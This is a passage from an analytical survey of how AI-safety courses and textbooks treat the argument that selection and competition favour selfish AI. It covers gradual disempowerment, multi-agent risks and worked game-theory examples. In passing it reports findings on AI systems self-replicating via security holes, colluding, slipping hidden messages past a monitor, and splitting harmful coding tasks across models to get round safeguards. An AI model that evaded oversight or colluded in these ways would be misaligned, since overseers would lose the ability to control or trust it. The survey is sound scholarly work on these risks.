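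They also regard natural selection as a matter of degree, following the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. In the clearest cases, offspring inherit from a few parents, changes are small, and nobody plans them. AI development is further from these cases because developers copy ideas from rivals, redesign systems in large leaps, and can partly predict what a change will do.

The textbook's definition of "selfish" has another weakness. If people copy an AI system because it serves them faithfully, its faithfulness spreads its information, so selection at the level of information can produce obedient systems as well as ruthless ones. Calling the obedient ones selfish adds nothing, just as saying that cocker spaniels' genes manipulate breeders by producing floppy ears adds nothing to the fact that people like floppy ears. The fox story doesn't address this case, because nobody in it decides which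 foxes breed. The foxes that share could win if a gamekeeper removed the ones that steal.

So the objection affects the step from "some AI systems spread more than others" to "selfish AI systems spread more than others". Hendrycks devotes only two paragraphs of the textbook section to why people would fail to select for safe systems. They describe how OpenAI moved from a non-profit to a capped-profit structure, and how Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded with safety as a priority, also gave in to commercial pressure. He acknowledges that no actual selection took place, because the researchers changed course in response to what they thought competition would do to them. The examples are therefore evidence of racing, but they don't show that careless AI systems spread more than careful ones.

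The second of the section's two remedies, selecting for AI that faithfully assists people, amounts to breeding, although the section does not discuss breeding. Hendrycks and his critics therefore agree on what would work but disagree about whether competition will allow it.

Boudry and Friederich's own case has weak points. They answer the objection that a clever AI system might hide its selfishness from its breeders by saying that the objection assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. But deception can spread without any selfish motive. In Harris's model, it spreads as long as programs that happen to mislead their human evaluators get more computing resources. Boudry and Friederich also concede that breeders who did not understand genetics sometimes produced poisonous crops. They count this as a failure of domestication rather than as blind evolution, but the crops were just as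 harmful to the people who ate them.

In the market experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues, charging for tokens drove down accuracy, a small example of how breeding for one trait can harm another. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82, and it was about as strong in the control without selection. In eight of the ten runs that charged for tokens, the whole final population descended from a single founder. Pilgrim and colleagues chose the task because they already knew of the link between accuracy and token use. A company that selects for low cost or high engagement may not know what else it is selecting for.

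### The exchange of 2026

The most direct reply to Boudry and Friederich is *Evolvable AI*, a paper by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. In passages that Boudry quotes, they argue that the comparison with breeding assumes central control. Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, so users, hobbyists and competitors all take part in selection. A company may select for docility, but a platform may then select for engagement, and an attacker for the ability to do damage.

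Boudry answers that breeding by many uncoordinated people is still breeding. Nobody ran a central programme for medieval crops or dogs, and the breeders' varied tastes pushed lineages in many directions, which makes it less likely that a single selfish type will win everywhere. An attacker who breeds a dangerous AI system is a threat, but the danger comes from the attacker's intentions.

This answer shows that the selection isn't blind, but not that anybody wants the result. Many breeders who each serve their own interest can end up in a collective action problem, like the firms in the example of the 100 agents. But that point doesn't establish the textbook's conclusion either, because it leaves open which traits selection will favor.

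Boudry also disagrees with Müller and colleagues about what would happen if AI systems began to copy themselves without supervision. They warn, again as quoted by Boudry, that imperfect attempts to control such systems would select for the ability to evade control, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Boudry accepts this and expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a truly catastrophic outcome.

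He presented his side to general readers in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) and, as Boudry recounts in *What Does AI Want?*, submitted a condensed version to the journal. In their July reply, Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for delay when the possible damage is irreversible. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and one in which models did so by exploiting security holes. They acknowledge that this copying was not yet a result of evolution, but say it makes uncontrolled evolution possible. They also find it alarming that they and Hendrycks have reached the same intuition. This agreement is weak support because they cite his paper and so did not reach the intuition independently.

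The experiments matter more because they make it harder to treat human control over copying as permanent, and Boudry and Friederich's reassurance depends on that control. They don't show that market competition breeds selfish AI, as the textbook claims. Selfishness also isn't the only possible danger. Pilgrim and colleagues cite warnings about uncontrolled evolution, including a 2026 paper by Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao, "Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous".

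### The same matter in the AI Safety Atlas

The Atlas covers this subject in separate places. Grey and colleagues sort risks into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks, which emerge when AI interacts with other complex systems such as markets. They treat racing as a factor that amplifies all of these risks, not as a category of its own. This makes sense, because a race by itself harms nobody but makes accidents and misuse more likely. In *Governance*, Martinet, Grey and Cizem list "race dynamics" as one of five systemic challenges, alongside proliferation, uncertainty, accountability and the distribution of power and wealth.

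Most of the rest is in AI Safety Atlas' *Systemic Risks*, a section of the chapter on risks. It compares the danger to the 2008 financial crisis, which no single bank caused, and warns that sensible decisions by companies, states and individuals could together reshape civilisation in ways nobody intended. Companies that don't automate may become uncompetitive, and each step towards automation makes the process harder to reverse.

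The longest illustration is the "production web", the story of automated companies from Critch's 2021 essay. The Atlas takes it from a 2023 paper by Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In the Atlas version, only the fastest companies survive, and people's lives improve at first as they hand over control. But the automated economy pursues measures that only roughly track human well-being, and it ignores costs that fall on outsiders. By the time it is using up the oxygen, people depend on it too much to switch it off.

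AI Safety Atlas gives the story more prominence than the 2022 technical course, where it was only optional reading. But the Atlas changes one part of Critch's idea. It explains "agent-agnostic" as meaning that the story can happen with or without AI agents (systems that act on their own). Critch meant that the outcome stays much the same whichever participants fill the roles. A student who learns only the Atlas version may miss why replacing one reckless company with a careful one would not help.

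The production web also involves selection, since slow companies die out and fast ones remain. Companies in the story vary, and some succeed more than others, but the story does not explain how new companies come to resemble the successful ones, so a reader could not check all three conditions against it.

The evolutionary argument itself appears in the last sentence of the section, after a passage on how human values may be at a competitive disadvantage. There, AI Safety Atlas says that evolutionary dynamics might favour aggressive behaviour and refers the reader to *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. The section's introduction also cites Hendrycks (2023) twice, but for the claim that people could permanently lose their influence over the future, without mentioning selection. Three more citations, to a 2024 work by Hendrycks, support points about disinformation, biased values and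 the concentration of power. CeSIA evidently knew his work well and used it freely, but took very little from his evolutionary argument.

This describes the section as of February 2026. The Atlas is revised over time (the governance chapter is already labeled "V2"), so a later edition may discuss selection at greater length.

### Grades, and what a student could do

The CAIS textbook gets an (a) because its main text includes the evolutionary argument. This is not evidence that the argument spread, however, since the same person wrote the paper and the book. The Atlas gets only a (b), but it is better evidence because it comes from a different organisation in a different country. It shows that the argument spread more as a reference than as something to teach.

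A student who has worked through the CAIS chapter could set up a two-player game and find its equilibrium, explain why two states might fight over something they could have divided, and check whether a population meets the conditions for selection. The student could also repeat the argument that selection favors selfish AI, but would be poorly prepared to answer the counterexample of dogs, which people bred to be friendly.

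A student of the Atlas could explain how AI systems that each work as intended can still lead to harm, give the production web as an example, and name racing as a reason other risks get worse. From these passages alone, the student could not work out when two developers would race or stop. The student would also know that evolution might favour aggressive AI, but not why.

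## Two papers of 2025 that gave courses new readings

Until 2025, a course organiser who wanted to teach multi-agent risk had to choose between research agendas, Critch's essay and an 84-page textbook chapter. Two papers from the start of that year later became course readings. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system rebelling. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies the ways groups of AI systems can do harm.

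Some people worked on both papers. Jan Kulveit, a lead author of the first, also led a section of the second. Jesse Clifton, whose research agenda was on the early Cambridge reading lists, co-led the second paper's section on conflict.

### Three ways for a group of AI systems to fail

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* is a 44-author report from the Cooperative AI Foundation. It leaves out risks that would arise in much the same way with a single AI system, so it does not cover the problem of aligning one system with its user. It classifies failures by whether people want the agents to cooperate and by how far the agents' goals agree.

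Miscoordination is failure among agents that want the same outcome. Two cars that both want to let an ambulance through can still block it if one moves left and the other right. Hammond and colleagues tested this case with two copies of the language model GPT-3.5. They trained one copy further on American rules, under which drivers yield to the right, and the other on Indian rules, under which they yield to the left. GPT-4 Vision described simulated scenes of a two-lane road with an ambulance approaching from behind. Each driver model then chose a move, such as changing lane or keeping its speed. A run failed if conflicting moves blocked the ambulance.

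The specialised pair failed in 31 of 40 runs (77.5%), compared with 2 of 40 (5%) for copies without the extra training. Drivers who chose left or right by coin toss would clash about half the time, so the specialised pair did worse than chance. Each car had learned a good rule, so testing either one alone would have missed the problem. The experimenters built the clash into the training, and they acknowledge that a simulation with a few possible moves may not reflect real traffic.

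This report defines conflict as any outcome in a mixed-motive setting that leaves room for a Pareto improvement, which is much broader than war. In the developers' game above, the outcome where both developers are hasty is conflict. The outcome where a hasty developer gets 5 and a careful one gets 0 is not, because any change would leave the hasty developer worse off. The definition therefore covers waste but not exploitation. Hammond and colleagues support their claim that AI agents are prone to conflict with a benchmark called GovSim, in which 15 language models managed shared fishing grounds, pastures and pollution. Even the best models avoided collapse only 54% of the time.

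Collusion is cooperation that people do not want. Many German petrol stations began adopting price-setting algorithms in 2017, and profit margins rose by 28% in markets with two competing stations. Collusion also threatens some AI safety methods, such as debate, from Ngo's week 5, in which two AI systems are meant to expose each other's errors. They would not do this if they were working together. Monitoring their messages might not be enough, since in one experiment GPT-4 got hidden messages past an equally capable overseer 26% of the time.

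Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating. They don't expect the same for conflict and collusion, which may get worse as AI becomes more capable because the agents' own aims work against the result people want.

### The seven risk factors

The report also lists seven mechanisms that can lead to these failures, largely regardless of what the agents want. It calls them risk factors.

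*Information asymmetries* arise when some agents know things that others don't. Suppose a seller's agent offers an item the seller has no use for, and knows only that the buyer values it between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely. At price p, the item sells with probability 1 − p/100, so the seller earns most on average by asking 50. Half of all buyers then refuse, though a sale at a lower price could have benefited both sides. A cleverer seller with the same information would ask the same price, which is why Hammond and colleagues doubt that general progress in AI will solve such problems.

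*Network effects* come from how agents are connected. To illustrate them, the researchers took 100 BuzzFeed news articles and had GPT-4 write ten factual questions about each. GPT-3.5 then rewrote each article repeatedly in different styles, such as for teenagers or with a humorous tone. After each rewrite, a fresh copy of GPT-3.5 answered the questions from the new version, and GPT-4 marked the answers. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% at the start to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. An editor who compared each version only with the previous one would see a loss of only about 6% each time.

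Hammond and colleagues present this as a spread of falsehoods and bias, but their test cannot distinguish a false statement from an omission, and a version for teenagers may simply leave out details. It is also unclear whether the number of agents matters, because GPT-3.5 did all the rewriting, and a single program that rewrote its own output eight times would probably lose just as much. The case is therefore borderline under the report's own rule about single systems. The models in both experiments are also several generations old, so the percentages don't show how current systems would perform.

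The two experiments point in different directions on whether it helps for agents to run on similar models. The untrained drivers coordinated because they were copies of the same model. But if most agents run on a few similar models, they may also share weaknesses and fail at the same time, which the report counts as another network effect.

*Destabilising dynamics* occur when systems keep reacting to each other. In 2011, two simple pricing bots on Amazon raised the price of a biology textbook to $24 million. If, for example, one bot always charges 30% more than its rival and the rival always charges 1% less, each round multiplies the price by 1.287, and a $50 book passes $1 million after 40 rounds. On 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Trading algorithms contributed to the crash, although later studies concluded that they did not cause it.

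Problems of *commitment and trust* arise when agents cannot make believable promises. Giving them that ability creates a new danger, because it also lets them commit to threats. Ransomware works better if victims believe the attacker will restore their data after payment. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union's "Dead Hand" system was meant to guarantee a nuclear launch even if the country's leaders could no longer order one, and its automation left little chance to correct a mistake.

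*Emergent agency* means that a group has goals or abilities that none of its members has. For example, one narrow system may plan research, another may predict the properties of molecules and a third may work out how to make them. Together they might design a dangerous chemical that none could design alone. Kulveit led the section on emergent agency, the only one of the seven without a case study. The authors knew of no example among advanced AI agents that posed an obvious risk.

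*Multi-agent security* covers attacks that become possible when there are many agents. In one study, researchers asked language models for code with security holes. Single models produced it less than 3% of the time. When the researchers split the work between a capable model with strict safeguards and a weaker one without them, the pair succeeded 43% of the time.

The remaining factor is *selection pressures*, the subject of section 3.3.

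### Selection as one factor of seven

In Section 3.3, which is about four pages long, Hammond and colleagues define selection pressures as forces that determine which characteristics and behaviours of a system thrive and which disappear. They compare the training of a single model to the growth of an organism, and they compare evolution to the choices that developers, consumers and regulators make about which models to use, copy or ban. But they also call gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model during training, the most salient selection pressure on today's most powerful systems. These descriptions don't fit together well, since growth changes one individual and selection changes the mix of a population. A student who compares the section with Lewontin's three conditions may wonder which population Hammond and colleagues mean.

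They are clearer about what selection may favour. They separate capabilities from dispositions, which are character traits such as vengefulness or dishonesty that an agent can have whatever its task. Undesirable dispositions may come from human data. For example, people often wrongly assume that one side's gain must be the other's loss, and a model can learn this from their writing. Such dispositions may also come from competition, for instance when developers select agents by how well they do compared with others.

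Suppose an agent can give up 1 point to make a rival lose 3. A developer who keeps the agents with the most points will tend to drop agents that do this, because they lose a point each time. If the developer instead keeps the agents furthest ahead of their rivals, agents that do this will tend to survive, because they gain 2 points on the rival each time. Hammond and colleagues treat as an open question whether agents trained on relative performance are more prone to conflict.

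Agents that adapt to each other can develop new capabilities that nobody designed. Agents that played hide and seek learned to use tools and coordinate, and in another experiment an agent learned to manipulate others through a shared communication channel. However, these results come from training in simple simulated worlds, not from a market.

The main evidence about dispositions is a 2024 experiment by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes, who co-wrote the report. Populations of Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini agents played a repeated social dilemma over several generations, and later agents could inherit strategies that had worked. Claude agents cooperated about 80–90% of the time throughout. GPT-4 agents started at around 70% and declined, and Gemini agents were often below 60%. The case study's title, "Cooperation Fails to Culturally Evolve among LLM Agents", is therefore misleading about Claude.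 The same kind of selection led to different outcomes in different models, which is evidence against the claim that selection among AI systems generally favours selfishness.

According to a footnote, selection is not the same as competition, which can exist even where adaptation is impossible. Two trading programs may compete, but if nobody ever changes or replaces them, no selection takes place. This is a useful correction for courses that treat a lesson on racing as a lesson on evolution.

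The section also recommends evolutionary game theory, in which the success of a behaviour can depend on how common it already is. The example of 90 cautious and 10 reckless agents could not show this because its growth rates were fixed. The stag hunt version of the developers' game, where a hasty player gets only 2 against a careful one, can show it if agents meet at random. If a share x of them is careful, a careful agent averages 3x and a hasty one averages 2x + (1 − x), or 1 + x, so careful agents do better only if x is above one half. At 60% they earn 1.8 against 1.6 and spread, while at 40% they earn 1.2 against 1.4 and die out. The same selection process can therefore lead to opposite results, depending on the starting mix. With the original payoff of 5, a hasty agent averages 1 + 4x and is always ahead.

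Hammond and colleagues say only that some kinds of training and selection *can* lead to undesirable behaviour, a more modest claim than Hendrycks's argument that natural selection favours selfish AI. In the same section, they cite his 2023 paper for just one route, competitive training. Elsewhere they describe his perspective as evolutionary but mostly limited to competitive pressures on firms and states. That undersells his paper, in which rivalry between firms matters because of the AI traits it favours. The emphasis does differ, though, since selection in his argument could act on AI systems that never meet, while Hammond and colleagues are mainly interested in how agents shape each other.

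They also discuss how to use selection for good. Developers could train agents in situations where cooperation benefits them, starting with easy ones, and test them with many kinds of partner, including hostile ones. Boudry and Friederich would call this breeding. The section barely covers whether competing companies would bother.

### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues start with institutions rather than AI agents. They set out their argument in six claims:

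1. Economies, states and other large social systems broadly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees this.
2. People keep these systems in line through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy. They also do so simply by being needed, because the systems run on human labour and thought.
3. If the systems come to need people less, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
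4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems depend on one another, so a problem in one can make the others worse.
6. If they drift far enough, especially together, people will be unable to command resources or influence events, and may not even be able to keep themselves alive.

The argument depends mostly on claim 2. A government that ignored its citizens' basic needs would sooner or later run short of workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think the influence this gives citizens is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

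The economy is the paper's most detailed case. Consumers account for about 70% of US GDP, and about 60% of GDP has gone to labour for over a century. Most people can buy things like coffee because they can earn money by doing useful work. If AI does the work instead, wages no longer support that demand. Companies have reasons to switch, since AI systems are easy to copy, don't get tired and face fewer regulations than human employees. Companies and workers also invest less in human skills when they expect automation, which makes replacement even more attractive.

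The paper distinguishes absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to afford basics such as land and energy, from relative disempowerment, in which they may be rich but have less and less influence. Suppose people direct 95% of an economy's income and AI systems direct 5%, and that the human part grows by 3% a year and the AI part by 20%. After 20 years, people have 81% more income than at the start, but their share has fallen to 47%. After 30 years, it is 16%. The growth rates are invented, but the cautious agents described earlier followed the same pattern, becoming a minority even as their numbers grew.

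States similarly depend on their citizens. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits has little reason to care whether its citizens feel represented. Politicians may still pass the laws but rely on AI systems to recommend, draft and even explain them. AI may also give the state much more influence over what people believe, making organised resistance harder.

In culture, AI systems may come to produce most of what people read and watch, and may even replace human companions. They could also change how culture evolves. Ideas and customs spread by imitation, and until now a culture that left its members unable to work or feed themselves would have weakened the society that adopted it. Once AI does the work, a society could adopt ideas that are very bad for people and still remain productive.

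These changes can reinforce each other. Voters might want the state to protect human jobs, but companies that profit from automation can use their wealth to lobby against protection and change public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think it is a mistake to rely on one system to correct another.

Competition explains why people would go along with all this. A company that insists on strict human oversight may lose to a rival that doesn't, and the paper applies the same reasoning to decision-makers at every level. Critch had already described a similar process among companies in his production web scenario. Kulveit and colleagues extend it to culture and the state, and they agree with Critch that making each AI system obey its designers would not be enough.

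### Would obedient AI prevent it?

The researcher Tom Davidson disputed this conclusion in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes from 2025 based on a couple of days with the paper. He finds the paper's perspective useful but thinks the convincing versions of the scenario either require misaligned AI or end with a few people holding power. He considers scenarios in which alignment succeeds and *everyone* still loses power perhaps ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

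On the economy, he points out that the loss of wages does not by itself transfer anything to AI. By default, humans still own the companies and machines, and they can have AI invest for them. Even if AI systems earned wages, they would be so easy to copy that competition might push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax anything above that. If people keep the money, he argues, they will also decide which culture sells.

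On the state, Davidson asks why the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would let themselves lose control. With aligned AI, they would have truthful advisers to warn them. They would also meet repeatedly, which can make cooperation stable, as in the calculation with δ above. He asks how strong the selection for ruthless competition is compared with these people's interest in staying in charge. This is a fair question, because the paper gives reasons for competitive pressure but doesn't estimate its strength.

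In a reply below the notes, Kulveit says he thinks the scenario would still happen even if AI did what its developers want and handled conflicts between their wishes reasonably well. Property and taxes work only as long as the state enforces them, so Davidson's remedies rely more heavily on the state. Culture also shapes what consumers want, so money does not reliably protect people against it. Above all, Kulveit expects an institution's AI to serve the institution rather than the person who heads it. Britain's tax authority, for example, still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king has little say in how it is spent.

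Another participant objected that English kings did not lose power gradually. Charles I was beheaded and James II was overthrown, which looks more like a violent AI takeover. Davidson asked why officials would not notice the problem and change the AI's goals, or why an AI loyal to the state would not pursue the state's formal aim of protecting its people.

Neither side has much evidence beyond analogies, but they disagree less than it first appears. Davidson accepts that most people could lose their influence through the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, without anyone plotting to seize power, but he doubts that the elite would lose theirs. His objection therefore weakens the sixth claim, about humanity as a whole, more than the first three. He also tried to make the best case for the paper and found it more convincing than he had expected. In that version, companies could make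 truthful AI but don't, because customers prefer flattery, so nobody gets a clear warning.

David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, later argued against relying on redistribution in an interview with 80,000 Hours. If people lived on government payments, they would get ahead by lobbying for larger ones. But the same resources might support millions of digital beings that seem more deserving, and supporting "legacy" humans could come to look irresponsible. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes further than the paper in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, treating the scenario as the default outcome if alignment succeeds and nothing more dramatic goes wrong first.

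A newer critique, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), challenges the assumption, shared by several gradual scenarios, that AI progress continues without interruption. The third claim depends largely on this assumption. If AI stopped improving while many jobs still needed people, those people would keep some of the influence that comes from being needed.

### Three uses of selection

Hendrycks makes selection central to his argument. Hammond and colleagues treat it as one of seven factors, and Kulveit and colleagues treat it as a background force.

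| | Hendrycks | Hammond and colleagues | Kulveit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What varies** | AI systems | Dispositions and capabilities of AI agents | Organisations and cultures, by how much they rely on people |
| **What selects** | Competition among those who build and use AI | Training, developers, users, regulators and other agents | Markets, rivalry between states, and the spread of ideas |
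| **Expected result** | Selfish AI | Depends on the conditions | Less human involvement |

Boudry and Friederich's objection about dogs is therefore a serious problem for an argument that ends in selfish AI, but a minor one for *Gradual Disempowerment*, whose argument works even if AI is obedient. If each company's AI loyally helps it outcompete companies that employ more people, human labour can lose its value.

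Kulveit and colleagues still have to show that organisations with fewer people in charge do better. They give specific reasons, such as lower costs and faster decisions, whereas Hendrycks relied more on a general tendency of evolution. Boudry and Friederich's example of airlines is a possible counterexample, but relative disempowerment could look like an economic boom, and people seldom punish companies for a boom.

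A course can assign either work and teach little about selection. *Gradual Disempowerment* uses the idea without setting out its three conditions. In Hammond and colleagues' report, the executive summary only lists selection pressures, and the introduction gives them a single line. Section 3.3 itself would support a (c) on the scale above. Other work that uses the report's list can also leave selection out. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of safety tests, cites the seven factors in its section on multi-agent risks. It then describes collusion, cascading failures, information leaks, emergent harmful behaviour and coordination failures, but not selection.

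## The Cooperative AI Foundation's course, 2024 to 2026

The Cooperative AI Foundation, which published *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, runs the only course entirely about cooperative AI. This field studies how to make AI systems able and inclined to cooperate with each other and with people, and how to use AI to help people cooperate. The Foundation wrote the course in 2024, rewrote it in 2025, and taught it over eight weeks in July and August 2026. The rewrite moved the evolutionary argument from optional to required reading.

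### The two versions

BlueDot Impact hosted the first version on its platform. Tilli's *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report* (2025) lists the curriculum among the Foundation's 2024 activities. *Cooperative AI Course* (2024), a September directory entry in the Civic Tech Field Guide, shows eight sessions. Three were optional background on game theory, machine learning, and AI safety, ethics and governance. The other five had a total of 8 hours and 50 minutes of main resources.

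Those five sessions introduced the field, then covered the skills and attitudes agents need to cooperate, the harm those skills could do, norms and institutions, and AI that helps people cooperate. The Foundation described the content as still under development, and it kept changing. For example, BlueDot Impact's *Cooperative AI*, the resource list for the first main session, later included Hammond and colleagues' report, which appeared in February 2025.

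The rewritten version probably dates from the second half of 2025, because its last part announces a fellowship in Cape Town for early 2026. It has eight parts and no background sessions. The material on game theory and machine learning is now in an appendix, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's *How to Engage with the Curriculum* links to it wherever a reading requires it.

The first part, *What is Cooperative AI?*, explains why aligning each AI system may not be enough when many of them interact. *Mixed Motive Settings* and *Large and Complex Systems of Agents* describe the problems. *Cooperative Agents* covers possible remedies in the agents, and *Cooperative Infrastructure* covers those in the rules and institutions around them. *AI for Human Cooperation* is about disagreements between people, *Back-fire Risks* is about the harm this research could do, and *Prioritisation* is about choosing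 what to work on.

| Part | Required time | Subjects of the main readings | One of the exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. What is Cooperative AI? | 1 h 35 min | Alignment and cooperation | Define the field in your own words |
| 2. Mixed Motive Settings | 2 h | Learning agents, conflict, an AI shopkeeper, selfish AI | Rank six situations from most cooperative to most competitive |
| 3. Large and Complex Systems of Agents | 3 h 45 min | Complexity, economies of AI agents, four risk factors | Propose three measures that could have limited the 2010 flash crash |
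| 4. Cooperative Agents | 4 h 30 min | Properties of cooperative agents, the repeated prisoner's dilemma, aversion to inequality | Explain why AI companies might not train this aversion into their agents unprompted |
| 5. Cooperative Infrastructure | 4 h 30 min | Institutions, mediators, contracts, norms, IDs for agents | Rewrite the prisoner's dilemma for two criminals whose community punishes informers |
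| 6. AI for Human Cooperation | 3 h 30 min | Tax policy, public deliberation, tools for coordination | Explain why an online deliberation system allows no direct replies |
| 7. Back-fire Risks | 3 h 15 min | Commitment, reading other minds, timing of technologies, collusion | Look for possible harms in the papers assigned earlier |
| 8. Prioritisation | 4 h 15 min | How to choose research, implications of multi-agent risk | Draft a personal research agenda |

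The required work adds up to 27 hours and 20 minutes, about three times the first version's total. The totals are not quite comparable because the old one counts only resources, while the new one also includes exercises, which take about half the time in Parts 2 and 3.

The 2026 run of the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Introduction to Cooperative AI* required 4.5 to 5.5 hours a week and offered a 90-minute discussion group led by someone working in the field. The required work and discussions together average just under five hours a week, so participants could apparently cover the whole curriculum in that time. They needed little prior knowledge but had to be comfortable reading academic papers. Earlier participants included a software engineer and a freelance journalist.

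Mixed-motive settings, complex systems and prioritisation now each have their own part of the course. The Foundation dropped several technical papers about agents that learn together, including one on learning to communicate. It also moved the possible harms of cooperation research from the third of five main sessions to the seventh of eight parts.

Races between developers hardly appear in either version. The closest example is the Part 4 exercise on aversion to inequality, where a company that trained its agents to be fair might lose customers to one that did not. The course also relies heavily on the Foundation's own view of the field. Sections of Hammond and colleagues' report take up at least 157 minutes of the required time, nearly a tenth of the total.

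### Few agents or many

The early courses covered racing through essays and a few simple games. The Foundation's course teaches game theory in Part 2 and complex systems theory in Part 3, because each is useful in cases the other handles poorly. Complex systems theory studies how large patterns arise from many interacting components. The Foundation says game theory may be the better model when there are few agents and each interaction has high stakes, while complex systems theory may be better when there are very many interactions, even if each matters little.

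One reason is the size of the payoff table, which needs a cell for every combination of choices. If each participant has two options, two developers need four cells and thirty trading programs need more than a billion. With that many programs, knowing the best choice for any one of them is also little help in predicting what the market will do.

The total effect of automatic reactions depends on how many more each one triggers. Suppose every automatic sale of a share triggers 0.9 further sales on average. One sale then leads to ten in total, including the first (1/(1 − 0.9)), and the market settles. If each sale triggers 0.98 others, the total is 50. Above 1, the selling keeps growing until something stops it. The average could rise simply because more programs watch the same signal, even if none of them works differently.

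This suggests answers to the exercise on the flash crash. A pause in trading would interrupt the chain of sales. Limits on the size of automatic orders would reduce the number of sales each order triggers, and monitoring could reveal how many programs respond to the same signal.

But a feedback model does not show whether two companies would keep an agreement to test their AI systems. That depends on what each would gain by breaking it, which a payoff table shows. The Foundation therefore has participants list situations suited to each method. Participants also consider how a situation can change type. For example, warehouse robots with one owner share a goal, but their interests would partly conflict if the owner sold half of them to a rival.

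Part 3 requires participants to read Section 3.3 of *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, on selection pressures, along with the sections on network effects, destabilising dynamics and emergent agency. The four sections take 80 minutes in total. One of the part's stated aims is for participants to be able to describe selection pressures as a risk factor. They have already read Hendrycks's conclusion about where selection leads by the time they reach this part.

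### Hendrycks as a reason to expect selfish agents

In Part 2, the Cooperative AI Foundation raises an objection to its focus: developers could simply make AI agents friendly and altruistic. It replies that developers can make money from agents that are also strategic and hard to exploit. It concedes that current language models are "very accommodating and not very strategic", and that no marked social dilemmas among them are causing harm (a social dilemma is a situation, like the prisoner's dilemma, where individual interest undermines the common good). It expects this to change, and assigns the opening of *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* to explain some of the reasons.

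The assigned pages are the abstract, the introduction and the overview up to the subsection on the structure of the argument. They take 15 minutes, which makes them the longest required reading in the part, where the readings take 49 minutes in total, but less than 1% of the required time in the whole course. One aim of the part is to discuss why future agents might behave more selfishly, but none of its exercises is about Hendrycks's argument. Participants who want to challenge it have to do so on their own or in the discussion group.

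In the first version, BlueDot Impact's *Differential Progress in Cooperative AI* listed a text called "Evolutionary Pressures" as optional. The list gives no author, but the text is very probably the section of that name in Hendrycks's textbook. The course therefore rose from a (b) to an (a) on the scale above. The argument's role also changed, from background to the possible harms of cooperative skills to a reason for studying mixed-motive settings at all.

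This is better evidence of spread than the CAIS textbook, because another organisation chose the text and required it. The assignment is certain only for the earlier edition. For the 2026 run, the Foundation renamed the part "Game Theory and Mixed-Motive Settings", and the public page lists topics but no readings.

The Foundation also makes a simpler argument that does not depend on Hendrycks. Part 4 of the course invites participants to imagine choosing their own AI assistant, and suggests that most people would prefer one that negotiates good deals for them to one that always puts the common good first. Here users do the selecting, and they select for agents that serve their interests, whereas the broader evolutionary argument often leaves open who selects and for what. Boudry and Friederich would call this breeding, but the breeders' control is not reassuring in this case because they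 want tough agents.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma with evolution

Part 4 includes a 30-minute interactive game, *The Evolution of Trust* by Nicky Case, in which simple strategies play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly and the successful ones multiply. The Foundation then asks participants to work out which features of the environment determined which strategies succeeded. Readers can do this on paper with just the developers' payoffs above.

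Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever its opponent did in the previous round. The other strategy in this example always defects, which means it is hasty in every round. Over ten rounds, two tit-for-tat players earn 3 per round, or 30 each. When tit-for-tat plays a constant defector, tit-for-tat earns 0 and the defector earns 5 in the first round, then both earn 1 in each of the other nine.

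| | Against tit-for-tat | Against constant defection |
|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat earns** | 30 | 9 |
| **Constant defection earns** | 14 | 10 |

If x is the share of tit-for-tat players and everyone meets at random, tit-for-tat averages 30x + 9(1 − x), or 9 + 21x. Constant defection averages 14x + 10(1 − x), or 10 + 4x. Tit-for-tat does better when 17x > 1, so its share grows once it exceeds 1/17, or about 6%.

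If each strategy multiplies in proportion to its score, tit-for-tat grows from 10% of the population to 31% after ten generations and 95% after seventeen. If it starts at 5%, it dies out. A small group of cooperators can therefore take over a population of defectors, but a lone cooperator in a large population cannot.

For n rounds, the same calculation gives a threshold of 1/(2n − 3), so tit-for-tat needs a smaller share of the population as the number of rounds grows. It can never get ahead with two rounds, needs a third of the population with three, and needs only about half a percent with a hundred. This kind of cooperation is hardest for AI agents that meet only once.

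In Hendrycks's example, foxes that share food lose out because they keep sharing with thieves. A fox playing tit-for-tat stops sharing with a thief after one round, and selection then favours it over the thief. So selection can also produce cooperation rather than selfishness, provided that cooperators meet often enough and remember who cheated them.

The result depends on which strategies exist, though. Suppose a new variant plays tit-for-tat for nine rounds and defects in the tenth. Against tit-for-tat it earns 9 × 3 + 5 = 32, more than the 30 that tit-for-tat earns against itself, so it spreads. Once it is common, a variant that defects in the last two rounds does better. Cooperation can unravel from the last round backward, as in the CAIS textbook's game with a known last round, even though no player here reasons about the last round.

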